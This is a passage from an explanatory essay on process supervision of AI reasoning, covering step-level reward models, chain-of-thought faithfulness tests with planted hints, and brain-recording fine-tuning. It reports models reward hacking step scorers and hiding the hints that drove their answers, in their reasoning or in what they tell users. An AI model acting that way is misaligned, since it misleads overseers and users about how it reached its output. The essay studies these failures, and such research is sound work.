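The two results can be reconciled. Uesato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 step labels, and their solutions averaged about six steps, so a wrong answer left few places where the mistake could be. In a long solution to a hard problem, a wrong answer does much less to locate the mistake, so step labels can add more information. Even in the DeepMind experiment, the reward model trained on steps did slightly better than the one trained on results. Lightman and colleagues' gain is also indirect evidence about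 reasoning, because a reward model that picks more right answers must be better at rejecting faulty solutions.

Uesato and colleagues give another argument for process supervision, though they didn't test it. Suppose developers reward an assistant for how satisfied its user is after a month. The assistant could get more reward by steering the user towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If a person instead scores each action on its merits, the assistant gains nothing by changing the user's later preferences. But the person has to understand the actions. Judging each decision in a computer chip's design takes an expert, even though anyone can score the layout by its area and power consumption.

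### Why DeepSeek did not rely on step scores

DeepSeek tried a process reward model while developing R1 and gave up on it. *DeepSeek-R1* lists three reasons:

1. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
3. A model that scores steps inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes resources and complicates the whole procedure.

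Each line of the café solution is clearly a step. But a reasoning model may try an approach, doubt it and abandon it, and it isn't obvious whether a mistake that the model later corrects should lose marks. DeepSeek says step scores are good for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but it found their benefit small relative to the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. It also says its failure doesn't show that rewarding steps can't work.

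Work in 2026 still largely addresses these problems. *PRO-Step* (2026) describes research on step scoring as concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic settles whether a step is correct. It extends step scoring to questions that a model answers by looking up documents, so the scorer must also check whether the documents support each step. *VeriGate* (2026) calls naive reliance on step scorers as the main reward "problematic", because models can exploit the scorers' errors.

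Some developers combine both kinds of feedback. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* mentions a method that rewards good reasoning about code only if the finished program works, so convincing reasoning earns no reward when the program fails. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the learned scorer with automatic checks based on the kind of input and output each operation should have. These checks are harder to fool, but they could confirm that a step returned a number without detecting that the number was wrong.

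### The written steps are outputs too

All these methods judge text that the model produces. A model could write perfect working but reach its answer another way, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it described carrying the 1. Process supervision therefore moves the proxy from the answer to the written working, but does not judge the computation behind it. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that most of a model's reasoning happens in its internal activity.

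Rewarding the steps partly answers the objection. A reasoning model writes its working before the answer and reads it back as it continues, so the text can be part of the computation as well as a report of it. If a problem is too long to solve in one pass through the network's layers, the model has to put some intermediate results in the text, so correcting the text corrects part of the process.

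Rewarding the steps seems to cover more of the process on some tasks than on others. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks. The maze models that did well after training on logs from other mazes are an extreme case, since the content of their logs couldn't have guided them.

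### Reasoning that leaves out the hint

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it mentions what influenced the answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

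Chen and colleagues (2025) used this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young, when a hint had influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Further reinforcement learning on outcomes raised these rates modestly before they levelled off. When such training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

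Young repeated the test on 12 open models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026, with 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured that answer and that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

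| Model | Hints acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Hints acknowledged, keywords and three other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |

The rates vary widely between models, and model size explains little of the difference. They also vary with the judge, by 30 percentage points for Qwen3.5-27B. DeepSeek-R1's rate is nearly double what Chen and colleagues found, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, a broader standard of acknowledgement and possible changes to the model. A single faithfulness percentage therefore means little without the details of the test. Some switches may also have happened by chance, in which case the model had no influence to report.

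How often models acknowledged a hint varied with the type of hint. They acknowledged the claim about an earlier conversation 35.5 per cent of the time, the professor's opinion 53.9 per cent and a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4 per cent. In a rougher keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the models' private reasoning but in 28.6 per cent of the answers they gave the user. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 per cent of its reasoning and in none of its answers.

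Hints towards the right answer are a bigger problem for process supervision than hints towards a wrong one. A careful grader might find the mistake that any justification of a wrong answer must contain, whereas the working for a right answer can be flawless even if the model got the answer from the hint. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, solving logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

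Training a model against judgements of its visible reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative. This is a reason to look for signals that don't come from the model's text.

### Scoring steps by a model's internal activity

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, take step scores from inside a mixture-of-experts model. This is a network with many specialised parts, called experts, and a router that gives each expert a probability for every token and runs only the few with the highest. The score for a step is

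C = M + H − D

where M is the average share of probability that goes to the chosen experts, H is the same average for the start of the step, and D is how much that share varies within the step. Deng and colleagues rescale each quantity to run from 0 to 1 within a solution. A step with values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2 scores 1.3, while one with 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9 scores −0.4 and would be the place to start again.

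They labelled steps this way with a 30-billion-weight model, then trained a separate scorer to predict the labels from the text alone. Several small models used the scorer to find and redo their weakest steps. The scorer did at least as well as two other automatically trained scorers in all 30 comparisons, and beat the better of the two by about 1.5 percentage points on average.

This makes step labels easier to produce but does little to answer the objection. The score measures something like confidence, and a model that always carries wrongly might do so confidently. Deng and colleagues also checked the signal against existing step scorers, which judge text, so the check can't show whether the signal detects a bad process when the written steps look good.

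### Training on brain recordings

Developers could also use human brain recordings as a form of process supervision, as *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault et al., 2024) proposes. A model would then learn to match people's brain activity as well as their words.

Researchers have tried this on a small scale. *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models* (2019) reports that fine-tuning BERT, an early language model, on brain recordings improved its predictions of activity in language areas. Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024), in *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, tested whether this kind of training also makes models better at language. They used brain recordings from eight people who each listened to 6.4 hours of stories in an fMRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow. For each person, they fine-tuned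 three small speech models of about 90 million weights each to predict the scans from the audio.

Two of the three models then predicted activity in the brain's higher language regions about 30 per cent better on a story held back from training. All three improved at most of the language tasks tested, such as speech recognition, though not consistently at recognising emotions. Scrambling the order of the scans removed the benefit, so extra training alone did not explain it.

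The gains may have come mainly from learning about the meaning of words, which the speech models could do more cheaply from text than from brain recordings. When Moussa and colleagues trained the speech models to match the internal activity of text models instead, performance improved on the two tasks where brain recordings had helped most.

The models seem to learn more than the quirks of one person's scans. *BrainWavLM* (2025) reports that speech models tuned on one person's recordings also predicted other people's recordings better. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) extends the finding to recordings from electrodes that measure the brain's electrical activity directly.

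However, the dataset is very small. At 200 words a minute, 6.4 hours of speech is about 77,000 words, while language models train on trillions of tokens. The scanner also produced only one image every two seconds, or about every seven words, so someone could finish adding 7 and 8 between images. Blood flow also lags several seconds behind the brain activity that causes it.

A brain recording is better described as another output than as the process itself, because it is a measurement that the process causes and the model learns to predict. Moussa and colleagues used a linear formula to turn the model's internal state into a predicted scan, so, as with Centaur, good predictions don't show that the model computes as the brain does. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* cites a comparison in which a model trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted English speakers'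 brain activity equally well, so such scores can't show which of these goals, if either, the brain is pursuing. Scores for how well vision models match the brain have also stayed roughly flat for six years.

Brain recordings can still rule out some substitutes that text can't, because two people can say the same words for different reasons and have different brain activity. But these experiments recorded people listening to stories or reading, which reveals little about motives. To train a model on honesty, researchers would need recordings of people who could gain by breaking a promise, and a way to distinguish a wish to be honest from a fear of getting caught. Even then, the model might learn to predict the honest pattern without acting on it, as Yudkowsky's actress can predict a person's mistakes without being prone to them.
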